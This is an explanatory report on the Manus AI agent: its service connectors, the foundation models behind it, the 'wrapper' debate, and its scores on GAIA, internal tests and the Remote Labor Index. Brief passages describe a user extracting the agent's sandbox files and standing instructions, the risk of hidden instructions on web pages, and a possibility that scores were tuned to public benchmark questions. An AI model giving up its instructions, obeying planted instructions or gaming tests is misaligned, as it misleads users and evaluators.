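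Manus listed Slack among the services that the agent could read and act in. Through a Slack app, people could also give Manus a task in a conversation and receive the answer there. Users could also start a task by forwarding an email to Manus. The Microsoft collaboration was less advanced. Leo described editing Word, PowerPoint and Excel documents within Microsoft's programs partly as something for the future.

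To connect a service, the user normally signed in on that service's own page and agreed to a list of permissions. The service then gave Manus a digital key limited to those permissions. This method, called OAuth, meant that Manus never received the password. Some services instead required the user to create a key and paste it into Manus. Users could also add their own connectors for services that Manus did not support, including a company's internal tools.

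Each connected service determined how narrowly users could limit Manus's access to it, although Manus told them that they controlled "exactly what Manus can access". Permission to read a mailbox normally covers every message in it, so a user could not limit the agent to emails from particular senders. Many connectors also let the agent make changes. According to Manus, the agent could answer Gmail messages, schedule meetings and update Notion databases.

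Leo demonstrated this with a receipt for bagels. The agent read the amount and the shop's name from a photograph, looked up an invented company's expenses policy in Notion, and entered the expenses on a Notion page. Leo had prepared the code in advance after an earlier version failed on stage, so the demonstration is better evidence of what a connector could do than of how easily a beginner could set one up.

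Manus took some precautions with connected accounts. When a user removed a connector, Manus deleted the saved credentials. If the user shared a finished task, other people could not see the connector's output, according to Manus, and the system hid any keys. When someone else joined a task to work on it, Manus switched the connectors off, because the guest could otherwise have asked the agent to read the owner's email. The guest could still reach files in the sandbox, including any that the agent had already saved from a connected account. Manus advised owners to check for such files before inviting anyone, or to copy what the guest needed into a new task.

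By December 2025, the organiser could give Manus access to her email through the Gmail connector, by logging in to Gmail in the cloud browser, or with Browser Operator. The connector gave the narrowest access because Google limited it to the permissions she had approved. With the other two methods, the agent could open any page she could, including her account settings, and only Manus's own rules about asking first kept it from changing them.

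## Which foundation models it relied on

Manus never disclosed which models ran the version that Meta bought. In March 2025 and again in October, Ji named some of the models the company used, and the two lists differ. By December the agent most likely used Claude for much of its work and models from Google and OpenAI for some tasks. It had probably stopped using the Chinese models it launched with.

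### What Manus disclosed at the launch

In its launch video, Manus said only that "several distinct models" powered the agent. Fortune reported that on 10 March, four days after the launch, Ji wrote on X that these were Claude and fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on examples of the work it will do. According to The Decoder, the Claude version was 3.5 Sonnet v1, and Manus was testing the newer 3.7 Sonnet.

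Two outlets reported the same statement from Ji, who designed the agent, so the model names are reliable for March. He did not say which parts of the work the Qwen models did.

### The extracted files

Ji gave these details after a user got Manus to hand over files from its sandbox. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, jlia0, published a collection of the agent's standing instructions and the definitions of its 29 tools. Neither the instructions nor the definitions name a model, so the identification of Claude depends on the first user's report and Ji's confirmation.

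Twelve of the tools operated the browser, five ran commands on the command line, and five worked with files. The other seven sent messages to the user, searched the web, published websites or ended the task. The instructions forbade plain text replies, so even a message like "I've started on your spreadsheet" had to be sent through a tool call.

The files also show that in March the browser software numbered the items on a page, and the model chose one by its number. If the software had missed an item, the model could give the item's position instead. The agent already had a planner, and it copied the planner's numbered steps into its to-do list in more detail. The list that Manus later dropped was therefore a second copy of the plan.

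Under its instructions, the agent had to open original pages rather than rely on the extracts in search results. Its reports had to be several thousand words long unless the user asked for something else, and the final version of a long document had to be longer than all its drafts put together.

Ji confirmed the basic design but warned that instructions users extracted by tricking the agent were usually hallucinations. Users interacted only with an "executor" agent, which had no access to the details of the planner or the other agents. The warning probably matters less for the executor's own instructions and tools, which match what Ji published in July, including the to-do file and the tool names beginning with `browser_` and `shell_`. The collection also has vague descriptions of the assistant's personality and abilities, which the model may well have made up when asked about itself.

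### Choosing a model for each task

By October, Manus no longer used any open-source models, Ji said in the LangChain talk. That would include the Qwen models it had fine-tuned. Ji gave cost as the reason, not quality.

Ji said the leading commercial models sometimes cost Manus less than open ones. An open model has no licence fee, but someone has to run it. At Manus's scale that would have required many servers, with a distributed KV cache to give each call access to the stored results from the previous one. Ji considered such a cache very hard to build with open-source software, while the large model companies already had one. Agents read much more than they write, so a good cache can reduce costs more than a low price per token.

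Ji called Anthropic's models the best choice for agents, but said Manus also used others. Ji recommended Claude for programming, Google's Gemini for work with images and other media, and OpenAI's models for complex mathematics and reasoning. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes produced interesting ideas when planning a task.

Ji phrased most of this as advice to other developers, so it isn't a list of the models Manus ran. But Ji also said the company did a lot of testing to decide which model to use for each part of a task. If the organiser of the swimming club uploaded a photo of a printed timetable, for instance, Gemini might read it and Claude then write the booking site.

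Switching models mid-task costs money because one model can't use another's KV cache. In the invented 50-step task, handing the record to a different model halfway through would add about 16 cents at Claude Sonnet's prices. Ji said a company could choose a model for each step only if it dealt with this problem. A sub-agent such as the planner can more easily use a different model, because it starts without the main agent's cache anyway.

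### The models in December

The evidence closest in time to the sale is an interview Ji gave in December 2025. *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (2026), a listener's notes on the interview, describes a strategy of using several models for their strengths in programming, media and reasoning. Ji had listed the same three strengths in October, so the approach had probably not changed. The notes don't match any model to a task.

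The blog post *Manus Experience* complained in July 2025 that Manus did not label the models behind any of its modes, so customers could not tell from the product which models they were using. Users on the company's Discord server guessed that the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Chat Mode on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The blogger thought this was probably right, but could not rule out that Manus had already moved the agent to Claude 4. The guess is weak evidence, and it was six months old by the time of the sale.

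The announcements of versions 1.5 and 1.6 did not clarify which foundation models Manus relied on. The Max agent may have used a stronger model than the other agents, a different design, or both.

Some articles about the sale still listed Alibaba as a supplier, including Siegler's *Manus: The Hands of AI Fate* (2025), published the day after Meta's announcement. This could have been true, since Alibaba also sells closed models, but Ji's October statement is better evidence than a list that looks much like the one from March.

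Access to Claude depended partly on where Manus was and who owned it. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech* says Manus moved to Singapore for access to such models. The article dates the move to 2024, but the founders moved in mid-2025.

In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms based in China, wherever they operated. Manus had Chinese founders, Chinese investors, including Tencent, and an American one, Benchmark. In October Ji still described Anthropic as a supplier, so the rule had not cut Manus off by then. Neither company appears to have explained whether Manus fell outside the rule or received an exception.

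### Why Manus did not train its own model

At the start of the project, Ji's team considered training its own agent model from an open-source base. Ji decided against it because of what had happened at an earlier company, where Ji had trained models from scratch to extract facts from text and search by meaning.

One round of training and testing there could take a week or two, and the product could not improve faster than the model. The team spent that time raising benchmark scores without knowing whether the scores mattered to customers. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 then came out, and these general models could do many language tasks from written instructions. Ji's own models became irrelevant "overnight", Ji wrote in the July post.

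Manus's engineers changed the text and tools around other companies' models, which let them release improvements in hours instead of weeks. They also expected the agent to improve whenever those companies released better models. Ji compared progress in models to a rising tide and wanted Manus to be "the boat, not the pillar stuck to the seabed".

According to the notes on the December interview, the team first tried to build a browser with a small built-in AI model that ran on the user's own computer. It gave up the project for several reasons, including that models of around 3 billion parameters were much worse than the leading models in the cloud.

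Manus also tried fine-tuning, an apparent compromise in which a company takes a strong open model and trains it only for its own product. Ji called it "another trap". The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Engineers normally have to choose a fixed list of actions the model can take and write a scoring rule for the current product.

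MCP disrupted this arrangement because it let users connect tools the engineers had never seen. A model trained only on the company's own browser and file tools may not use a customer's accounting software well. Ji thought training a model to handle any tool would amount to building a foundation model, which the large AI companies were already doing.

The product's history supports Ji's argument. Manus cut its set of tools and rebuilt the agent several times between March and October. A model trained on the March tools would have needed retraining at least once, and perhaps after every rebuild.

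But a company that makes both the model and the agent can train them together. The host of the LangChain talk pointed out that Anthropic could do this with Claude Code, its programming agent. Ji did not dispute the advantage, and said that a company with enough resources could try reinforcement learning. Manus had to work around other companies' training. For example, it tried not to name its tools after ones a model had been trained to use, because the model might expect them to work the same way.

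In October, Manus was still exploring ways to learn from its users without training a model. Ji gave the example of charts with Chinese, Japanese or Korean labels, which often came out wrong because of the font. Many users made the same correction, and Ji wanted the agent to use that correction in other people's tasks.

Ji did not rule out training a foundation model later. According to the notes on the December interview, the policy was not to build one "too early". Ji also expected the best application companies to develop some model capabilities of their own.

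### Whether Manus was only a wrapper

Soon after the launch, ChinaTalk's *Manus: China's Latest AI Sensation* (2025) asked, "Did a wrapper just best OpenAI and Anthropic?" A wrapper is a product built around someone else's model, and the word often implies that the product adds little. Ji's own statements confirm that Manus was a wrapper in the literal sense. People disagree about how much its scaffolding added and whether competitors could easily match it.

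The "wrapper" label was an advantage when the US Treasury examined Benchmark's investment in Manus. The news site Semafor reported in May 2025 that several American law firms had told Benchmark the restrictions on investing in Chinese AI did not apply, because Manus was a wrapper and not developing its own models. The law firm Proskauer also identified model development as one of the main issues, because it would have brought Manus under the duty to notify the Treasury.

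The lawyers were interpreting a regulation for an investor that wanted to make the deal. Their view still fits what Ji disclosed, provided fine-tuning Qwen did not count as developing a model. It is good evidence that Manus had no foundation model of its own, but it has little bearing on how good the scaffolding was.

#### The case against Manus

Manus depended on suppliers that were also its competitors. *Manus at $90M/year*, by the research firm Sacra, describes how OpenAI combined its browsing, research and programming tools in ChatGPT agent, and how Anthropic added web search and parallel sub-agents to Claude Code. Both companies could offer an agent without paying another company for the model. They could also train the model for the agent, and in principle they could raise the prices Manus paid or cut off its access.

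Meta's purchase made this problem worse. Siegler asked whether companies that competed more directly with Meta would keep supplying models to Manus, and expected Meta to eventually want its own models to run at least part of the agent.

Manus also relied on its model suppliers for some of its safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that OpenAI could coordinate safety measures from the model through to the finished ChatGPT agent, which most developers of similar products could not do. Ji had already said that Manus needed its suppliers' help to defend against hidden instructions on web pages.

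The basic design was also easy to copy. Within days of the launch, developers from the open-source project MetaGPT released a free imitation, OpenManus, and said the prototype had taken them three hours. In a comment under the extracted files, another developer advertised a command-line agent with "every tool that manus has" and said its core had taken three days to build. Having the same tools does not make an agent a finished product, but Manus's loop, tools and instructions were clearly public knowledge.

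#### The case for Manus

Building on other companies' models was normal. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and only the leading AI laboratories and some Chinese developers ran their own models. A company could build a large business this way, at least for a time. Cursor, an AI code editor that also relied heavily on other companies' models, had annual recurring revenue of $500 million in May 2025, according to Sacra.

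Manus could also choose among suppliers, whereas OpenAI had a reason to use its own models in ChatGPT agent. If Google released a better model for reading images, Manus could use it for that part of a task. Having a choice of suppliers also gave the company some protection against a price rise, but less against losing access to Claude, which Ji considered the best model for agents.

Another argument is that the large labs had neglected product features. A speaker on ChinaTalk complained that OpenAI's o1 Pro could not accept documents and that Claude could not search the web, partly because nobody had made these features a priority. Manus was at least trying to build an agent for practical jobs such as booking train tickets. This argument was strong in March 2025 but much weaker by December, because OpenAI and Anthropic had added many of the missing features.

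The model Manus used at launch, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is better evidence that the scaffolding mattered. Anthropic had released it in June 2024, so other developers had been able to pay to use it for almost nine months. Any of them could have built the same agent, but Manus was the one that attracted so much attention. A good video and a shortage of invitation codes also helped attract it, though, and the fine-tuned Qwen models may have contributed to the results.

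Ji suspected that a company without its own foundation model could achieve so much because models already had most of the underlying ability to act as agents, and the difficulty was getting them to use it. Ji compared this to the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relayed Ji's theory in the spring of 2025.

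If Ji was right, good scaffolding could bring out abilities that a plain chatbot left unused. But OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further, so the comparison also suggests that model companies could bring out those abilities themselves and reduce the need for scaffolding.

OpenManus copied the design of Manus but was not an equivalent product. The index considered OpenManus but left it out of its 30 agents. It does not give a reason for each exclusion, but it required products to work without software engineering skills, and users of OpenManus had to install it and arrange their own access to a model. Manus supplied the virtual computers, paid data services, hosting and saved logins together. In the December interview, Ji described building agents as "doing 1000 small things right, not 3 big things". A competitor could copy each of these, but copying all of them would take longer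 than three hours.

#### Evidence that could settle it

A direct test would run one model on the same tasks and budget in two sets of scaffolding, Manus's and a simple free one such as OpenManus. If the results were about equal, the critics would be right that Manus added little to the quality of the work. If Manus did much better, the model alone could not explain the difference. Outsiders could not run this test properly, because Manus neither named its models nor let customers choose them.

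Manus could have measured how much its scaffolding adds to the underlying model, but it has not published such a comparison. Its own tests with weaker and stronger models show only how much the agent gains from a better model. Independent benchmarks compare whole products, so they can't separate the two effects either. But ChatGPT agent was not clearly ahead of agents built on rented models in those benchmarks, which counts against the critics.

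A better model might not determine whether Manus could keep its customers. Sacra's estimate of $90 million in annualised revenue for August 2025 suggests that Manus hardly grew between the summer and October. OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent in July, so competition from a supplier may have caused the slowdown. Revenue then grew quickly after Manus released version 1.5, while ChatGPT agent was still on sale. That growth is evidence against the idea that customers would leave as soon as a supplier offered its own agent, but it covers only two months.

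## The company's own test results

Manus published test results for its agent three times in 2025: at the launch in March, with version 1.5 in October and with version 1.6 in December. The March results came from GAIA, a public benchmark, so outsiders could compare them with other companies' scores. Manus used its own tests for the later results and released little more than a few percentages.

### What GAIA tests

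Researchers from Meta, Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project published GAIA's 466 questions in November 2023. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) looked for questions that people understand easily but that take several steps to answer. Every question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list, so a program can mark it. An agent gets no credit for a good method or a nearly correct answer.

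Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. To answer one of them, the agent has to find a particular acne trial on a US government website and copy the number of patients enrolled, which is 90.

Level 2 questions take about five to ten steps and usually several tools. In one example, the AI has to use a photograph of a pint of ice cream to work out how far the ice cream's butterfat content is from the federal standard that Wikipedia gave in 2020. Others come with a file, such as a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales.

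Level 3 questions can take any number of steps. One question starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who looks smaller, find the astronaut group that person belonged to, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space, not counting those who never flew.

People answered 92% of the questions correctly and took between 6 and 17 minutes each, depending on the level. GPT-4 with plugins, which were add-ons for tasks such as browsing, answered 15% correctly.

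GAIA tests only part of what Manus sold. The agent never has to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting, and all the questions are in English. GAIA could include a question about one pool's ticket price, but not a task like building the swimming club's booking site.

### The launch scores

On its launch page, Manus (2025) claimed the best results yet at all three levels and compared its agent with Deep Research, a web research tool OpenAI had released a month earlier. eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI’s?* published the scores the same week, and they also appear in a copy of the page on Manus's hosting service. The table adds a column from OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* that Manus left out, as well as the number of questions at each level whose answers are public.

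| Level | Public questions | Manus | Deep Research, one attempt | Deep Research, 64 attempts | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 86.5% | 74.3% | 78.7% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 86 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 26 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 58.0% | 42.3% |

Manus reported its score as "pass@1". *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on another agent, defines pass@N as the chance that at least one of N separate attempts is correct, so pass@1 is the score from a single attempt. In the column Manus left out, OpenAI's Deep Research beat Manus at Levels 2 and 3, but OpenAI got those scores by combining 64 attempts at each question. Leaving the column out was reasonable, since few customers would run the same task 64 times.

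Manus also wrote that it tested the agent in standard mode, with the same configuration its customers used. If so, the scores did not depend on an unusually expensive setting.

The launch page doesn't give an overall score. Weighting the scores for the three levels by the number of public questions in each gives Manus about 73%, compared with the 67.4% that OpenAI reported for a single attempt. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Manus at 86.5% overall, but that is only its Level 1 score.

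Manus's lead over Deep Research was about ten questions out of 165. Most of it came from Level 1, and the difference at Level 2 was about one question. A score of 73% on 165 questions has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points either way, so the result suggests that Manus was better at such questions but doesn't establish it.

Manus did not say whether it had used GAIA's public questions or the 301 whose answers the maintainers keep secret. It probably used the public ones, because its Level 3 score of 57.7% matches 15 correct answers out of the 26 public questions at that level, and no whole number out of the 49 secret ones gives that percentage. An agent with a web browser could come across public answers online, or its model could have learned them in training. There is no evidence that either happened with Manus, but the company did not describe any precautions against them.

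The score looks high for its time compared with independent tests on the public questions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 23 runs by a Princeton project that combined 14 models with two sets of scaffolding. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 4, got 64.8% and cost $666 to run. None of the runs reached 73%, although several of the models were newer than the version of Claude that Manus launched with.

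The same project also provides some evidence missing from the debate over whether Manus was only a wrapper. On its results page, *GAIA Benchmark*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a high reasoning budget scored 64.2% in one set of scaffolding and 35.8% in the other. Scaffolding can therefore change a model's score by almost 30 points, so Manus's may well have contributed a lot to its launch results. Manus could also have adjusted its agent to the public questions before the final run, which would have raised the score without improving the product for customers.

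The scores are from March 2025, and Manus rebuilt the agent several times in the nine months between then and the sale. The release posts for versions 1.5 and 1.6 contain no GAIA scores.

### GAIA in 2026

GAIA is now nearly solved. The top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* in mid-2026 scored 93.4% on the secret questions, slightly above the human score. The maintainers had closed the leaderboard for the public questions because it was "no longer informative". In April, Steel.dev listed 17 entries that scored 87% or higher, most of which combined models from several companies.

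Manus's 73% would be far down that list, but the comparison is rough because the questions differ and the official leaderboard shows only each system's best run. More ordinary agents also score below the top of the list. In Princeton's later reliability tests, published as *Benchmark*, the most accurate of 15 agents answered 79.2% correctly.

The leading entry came from CustomGPT.ai, a company that sells agents to businesses. *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) describes how a handful of engineers built it in five months for about $30,000, without training a model. They had the system check every action and gave it fallbacks, including seven ways to fetch a web page. They also blocked its access to GAIA's data.

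The cost is the company's own estimate, but GAIA's maintainers marked the answers. The result supports Manus's view that good scaffolding can get much more out of rented models. It also casts some doubt on the idea that scaffolding protects a company from competitors, since a small team could build this one cheaply.

### How Manus tested the agent after the launch

Manus soon lost confidence in GAIA. Ji said in the October talk that the benchmark had turned out to be "super misaligned" with what customers wanted, because they disliked some models that scored well on it. The criticism is fairly credible, since Ji was playing down a test on which Manus had claimed a record. It also fits the test's design, because GAIA tests for short answers, while many customers wanted reports or websites.

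By then Manus used three kinds of evaluation. It asked users to rate every completed session from one to five stars, and Ji called the average rating the "gold standard". It ran automated tests with answers a program could check. It also had interns judge work such as websites and charts, because Ji's team found it very hard to automate judgments about whether something looked good.

The automated tests still included public benchmarks, but most benchmarks only required the agent to find and read information, so Manus had added tasks that required it to act. The sandbox made this practical. For example, Manus could have the agent book a lane on a test copy of a pool's website, then check the database for the booking and reset everything for the next attempt.

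Star ratings have an advantage over any benchmark because they come from real customers with real tasks. But users can only rate what they notice. If the agent put a child's ticket price in the organiser's spreadsheet, she might give it five stars and find the mistake weeks later. Asking for ratings after completed sessions could also miss people who gave up halfway through. The automated tests could catch a wrong price, so the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

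### The claims for version 1.5

In October 2025 Manus announced that the average task took just under 4 minutes, down from 15 minutes in April. It did not say whether the two averages came from the same tasks. If the averages came from ordinary use, customers asking for more small jobs could explain part of the drop.

A shift toward shorter tasks is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If long jobs always took 20 minutes and short ones 2, long jobs would have to go from 72% of all tasks to 11% for the average to fall from 15 minutes to 4 without the agent getting any faster. Dropping the to-do list had also saved steps. The agent very probably became faster, though perhaps by less than the fall in the averages. On an outside benchmark's own tasks, it took an average of about 500 seconds (roughly 8 minutes).

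Manus also claimed a 15% improvement in task quality over "earlier versions" on its internal benchmarks. It did not name those versions or explain how it measured quality. The 15% could mean a relative increase, such as from 60 points to 69, or a gain of 15 points, such as from 60 to 75.

Manus's third claim was that user satisfaction had risen by 6%. If this refers to the star ratings, it could mean a rise from 4.0 stars to 4.24. Manus didn't give the period, the number of ratings or the version it was comparing. Users may also have been happier mainly because they got results sooner, in which case the speed and satisfaction figures partly measure the same improvement.

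### The claims for version 1.6 Max

Manus reported in December that satisfaction with Max, the stronger agent released with version 1.6, had increased by "over 19.2%" in double-blind testing, in which neither the raters nor the people running the test know which version produced which result. This is a better method than comparing ratings before and after a release, because people often expect a new version to be better and may rate it higher for that reason.

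Manus didn't say in the announcement how many people took part, who they were, what tasks they judged or which agent they compared with Max. If Manus used its five-star scale, the earlier agent's average was at most 4.19, since a 19.2% increase from anything higher would exceed five stars. Manus also claimed that Max completed far more tasks on the first attempt, but gave no figure.

Manus published its internal benchmark results as a chart and did not repeat the scores in the text. The figures below come from Dudov's article on the news site Aigazine, and Manus has not confirmed them in writing.

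| Category | Previous version | 1.6 Max | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web development | 62.8 | 80.0 | 17.2 |
| Data analysis | 67.0 | 83.0 | 16.0 |
| Parallel processing | 70.0 | 82.4 | 12.4 |
| Information retrieval | 71.4 | 81.0 | 9.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 72.8 | 82.2 | 9.4 |

Manus singled out spreadsheets as a strength of Max. If Dudov's figures are right, spreadsheet scores improved the least of the five categories, and Max scored slightly higher in data analysis and parallel processing than in spreadsheets. The biggest gain was in web development, which had been the weakest category.

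The "previous version" was presumably 1.5, but neither Manus nor Dudov says so. If it was the cheaper Lite version rather than the full agent, it would have been easier to beat. A customer also could not tell whether the improvement was worth paying for without knowing how much more time and how many more credits Max used.

Engineers can use a private benchmark to see whether a change has helped and which kinds of work still go wrong, if they give both versions the same tasks and mark the results in the same way. The five gains are reasonable evidence that Max was better than its predecessor at the sort of work Manus tested, and the satisfaction result also supports this.

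The strength of the evidence depends partly on the number of tasks, which Manus did not disclose. Suppose a category had 50 tasks, each marked pass or fail, and the pass rate rose from 62% to 80%. That would be nine more passes, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 points if each version had done a separate set of tasks. With 500 tasks, it would be between 5 and 6 points. Testing both versions on the same tasks would normally narrow the margin, but Manus did not publish a margin of error.

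Engineers who use the same tests every month can also improve the test scores more than the product without intending to, because they will keep the changes that raise the scores. A customer whose work is unlike the test tasks may then see a smaller improvement.

It's also unclear what a score of 80 in web development means. It could be the share of websites that worked, or an average mark the interns gave for appearance and function. So we can't conclude from it that Max built four out of five websites successfully.

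The internal scores also don't show how Manus compared with its competitors, because the company published no other product's results on the same tasks. Even if it had tested a competitor such as ChatGPT agent, the tasks would probably have favoured Manus, because the company had modelled them on what it called "real-world user scenarios" and had spent months improving its agent on that kind of work.

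## Independent tests against competing agents

Two groups of outside researchers tested Manus and competing agents on the same work. Manus came first in both tests, but by only one project out of 240 in one and about one task out of 104 in the other. These results place it among the leading agents of 2025, roughly level with OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, but do not establish that it was the best.

### Freelance jobs as a test

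The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, published the harder test in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an agent could do a whole freelance job well enough for a client to accept it.

The researchers hired 358 freelancers through the marketplace Upwork and bought examples of their past work. After filtering these and adding some work from other sources, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a client's brief, the files that came with it and the finished work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives several examples. In one, the client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a one-minute animated advertisement to go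 with a recorded voice-over.

The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean was 28.9 hours, because a few projects were very long.

Manus's customers usually gave it much smaller tasks than these projects. According to the company, the agent took under four minutes on the average task in October 2025, so a low score on these projects doesn't mean that it failed nearly all of its customers' tasks.

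However, project length may not have been the main difficulty. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models completed long projects about as often as short ones. The models could finish in minutes some digital art or programming work that would take a person hours, but they still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

Mazeika and colleagues also left out some work that Manus advertised. They excluded back-end development because judges could not easily examine it on a web page, so the swimming club's booking site would probably not have qualified. They dropped the category for articles and similar writing because AI could already do many of those jobs. Manus might have scored higher if the set had included such work, but so might its competitors.

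### A lead of one project

Each agent received the brief and the files, a list of file formats the judges could open, and an instruction not to ask questions. A project passed if a majority of three judges found that the agent's work met the brief as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Value of completed projects | Elo score |
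|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 411 |

The project counts in the table are calculated from the percentages the researchers published. The paper describes a private set of 230 projects for scoring, but the published rates apparently include the ten public projects too, because six projects out of 240 is exactly 2.5%, while six out of 230 would be 2.6%.

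Manus therefore beat Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 by one project. If the 240 projects are a sample of similar freelance jobs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Manus completed six projects to ChatGPT agent's three, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the two agents had no successes in common, nine coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about half the time.

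The six projects Manus completed were worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. They averaged about $287 each, less than the $633 average for all projects.

The judges also compared two agents' results for the same project and chose the one closer to what a client would accept, or the better one if both were acceptable. The researchers turned these choices into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. An agent that is *d* points ahead of another should win a share of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons, counting a draw as half a win. By that formula, Manus should win 56% of its comparisons with Grok 4 and 58% of those with ChatGPT agent.

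The Elo scores are better evidence of a lead than the automation rates, because they also reflect how close an agent came on the projects it failed. But the typical pair of agents was compared on only 25 projects, and a 56% win rate over 25 projects is 14 wins and 11 losses. Manus probably had a small advantage over its opponents taken together, but there were too few comparisons to tell whether it was better than Grok 4.

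### How far to trust the ranking

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but chance could explain nearly all of that agreement. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

The researchers' follow-up checks are more useful. The researchers re-examined every result the judges had accepted. Two of them also reviewed results from 50 random projects and found no wrong rejections. They calculated with 95% confidence that the judges had wrongly rejected at most 5.8% of results. That rate would still allow up to 13 wrong rejections among the 234 projects Manus failed, more than twice the number it passed. The ranking of the agents is therefore much less certain than the finding that their pass rates are low.

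The agents also worked under different conditions. Manus and ChatGPT agent were tested as finished products, without extra scaffolding. The researchers ran GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands, an open-source agent that works through the command line, and gave them tools for making images, speech and video. Sonnet 4.5 used software from Scale that let it operate a desktop.

GPT-5 completed four projects with the OpenHands scaffolding but only two with Scale's. That difference is larger than Manus's lead over second place, so better scaffolding could easily have put Grok 4 or Sonnet 4.5 first.

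Manus did most of its work for the test in June 2025 and the rest in September, so the paper's scores describe the agent before version 1.5. It was competing mostly with newer systems, since ChatGPT agent came out in July, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September.

### What went wrong in the projects

The researchers sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' results, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. One result could have several of these faults.

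Some failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes, or a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Others would have taken longer to notice, such as a floor plan that did not match the client's sketch. The researchers thought many failures happened because agents could not check their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where someone has to look at the result and try it out.

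These percentages pool all the agents, so they don't show how often Manus delivered a broken file or incomplete work. Manus could at least use its own browser to open a website it had built, which should have helped with one kind of checking. The successes, also pooled, were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports, data collection and interactive charts. Manus advertised several of these uses.

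### Versions 1.5 and 1.6 Max

Scale later tested two newer versions of Manus, including 1.6 Max, the strongest agent Manus sold when Meta bought the company. This appears to be the only published outside test of version 1.6. The rates below come from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the project counts are again calculated from those rates.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
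|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.5 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% | 38 |

Manus had claimed a 15% improvement in quality for version 1.5 and larger gains for 1.6 Max. One extra project across both releases does little to support those claims, but it doesn't refute them, because a 15% improvement on six projects is less than one project. A client might also reject work that had improved a great deal, such as a video that runs the full eight minutes instead of eight seconds.

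The news site TestingCatalog called Manus the state of the art when it reported Meta's purchase, because of the 2.5% score. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in November, a month before the sale, and that model completed nine projects, compared with seven for Manus 1.6 Max. The difference of two is no more conclusive than Manus's earlier lead of one, but it suggests that Meta had not bought an agent that was clearly ahead of the others.

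The leading scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, almost twice the score of the next model. Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all 22 remaining projects.

The July result is probably out of date. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on tasks from their workplace, the research institute Epoch AI. Both models averaged 65%. That test gives partial credit, so its scores are not comparable with automation rates, but models this strong would probably raise the leading score on the freelance projects.

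The gap between Manus 1.6 Max and Fable 5 also reflects a change in the test. For the three models it added in July, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and spent up to $50 on each project, or $150 for Fable 5. Agents in the original test cost an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30. The newer models also had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The Manus results date from before these changes, so the leaderboard doesn't show how much better 1.6 Max would have done with the same help.

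A high score still wouldn't mean that an agent could replace a freelancer. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer often has to ask the client what they want before starting, and the index excludes work that depends on such conversations.

### Everyday tasks

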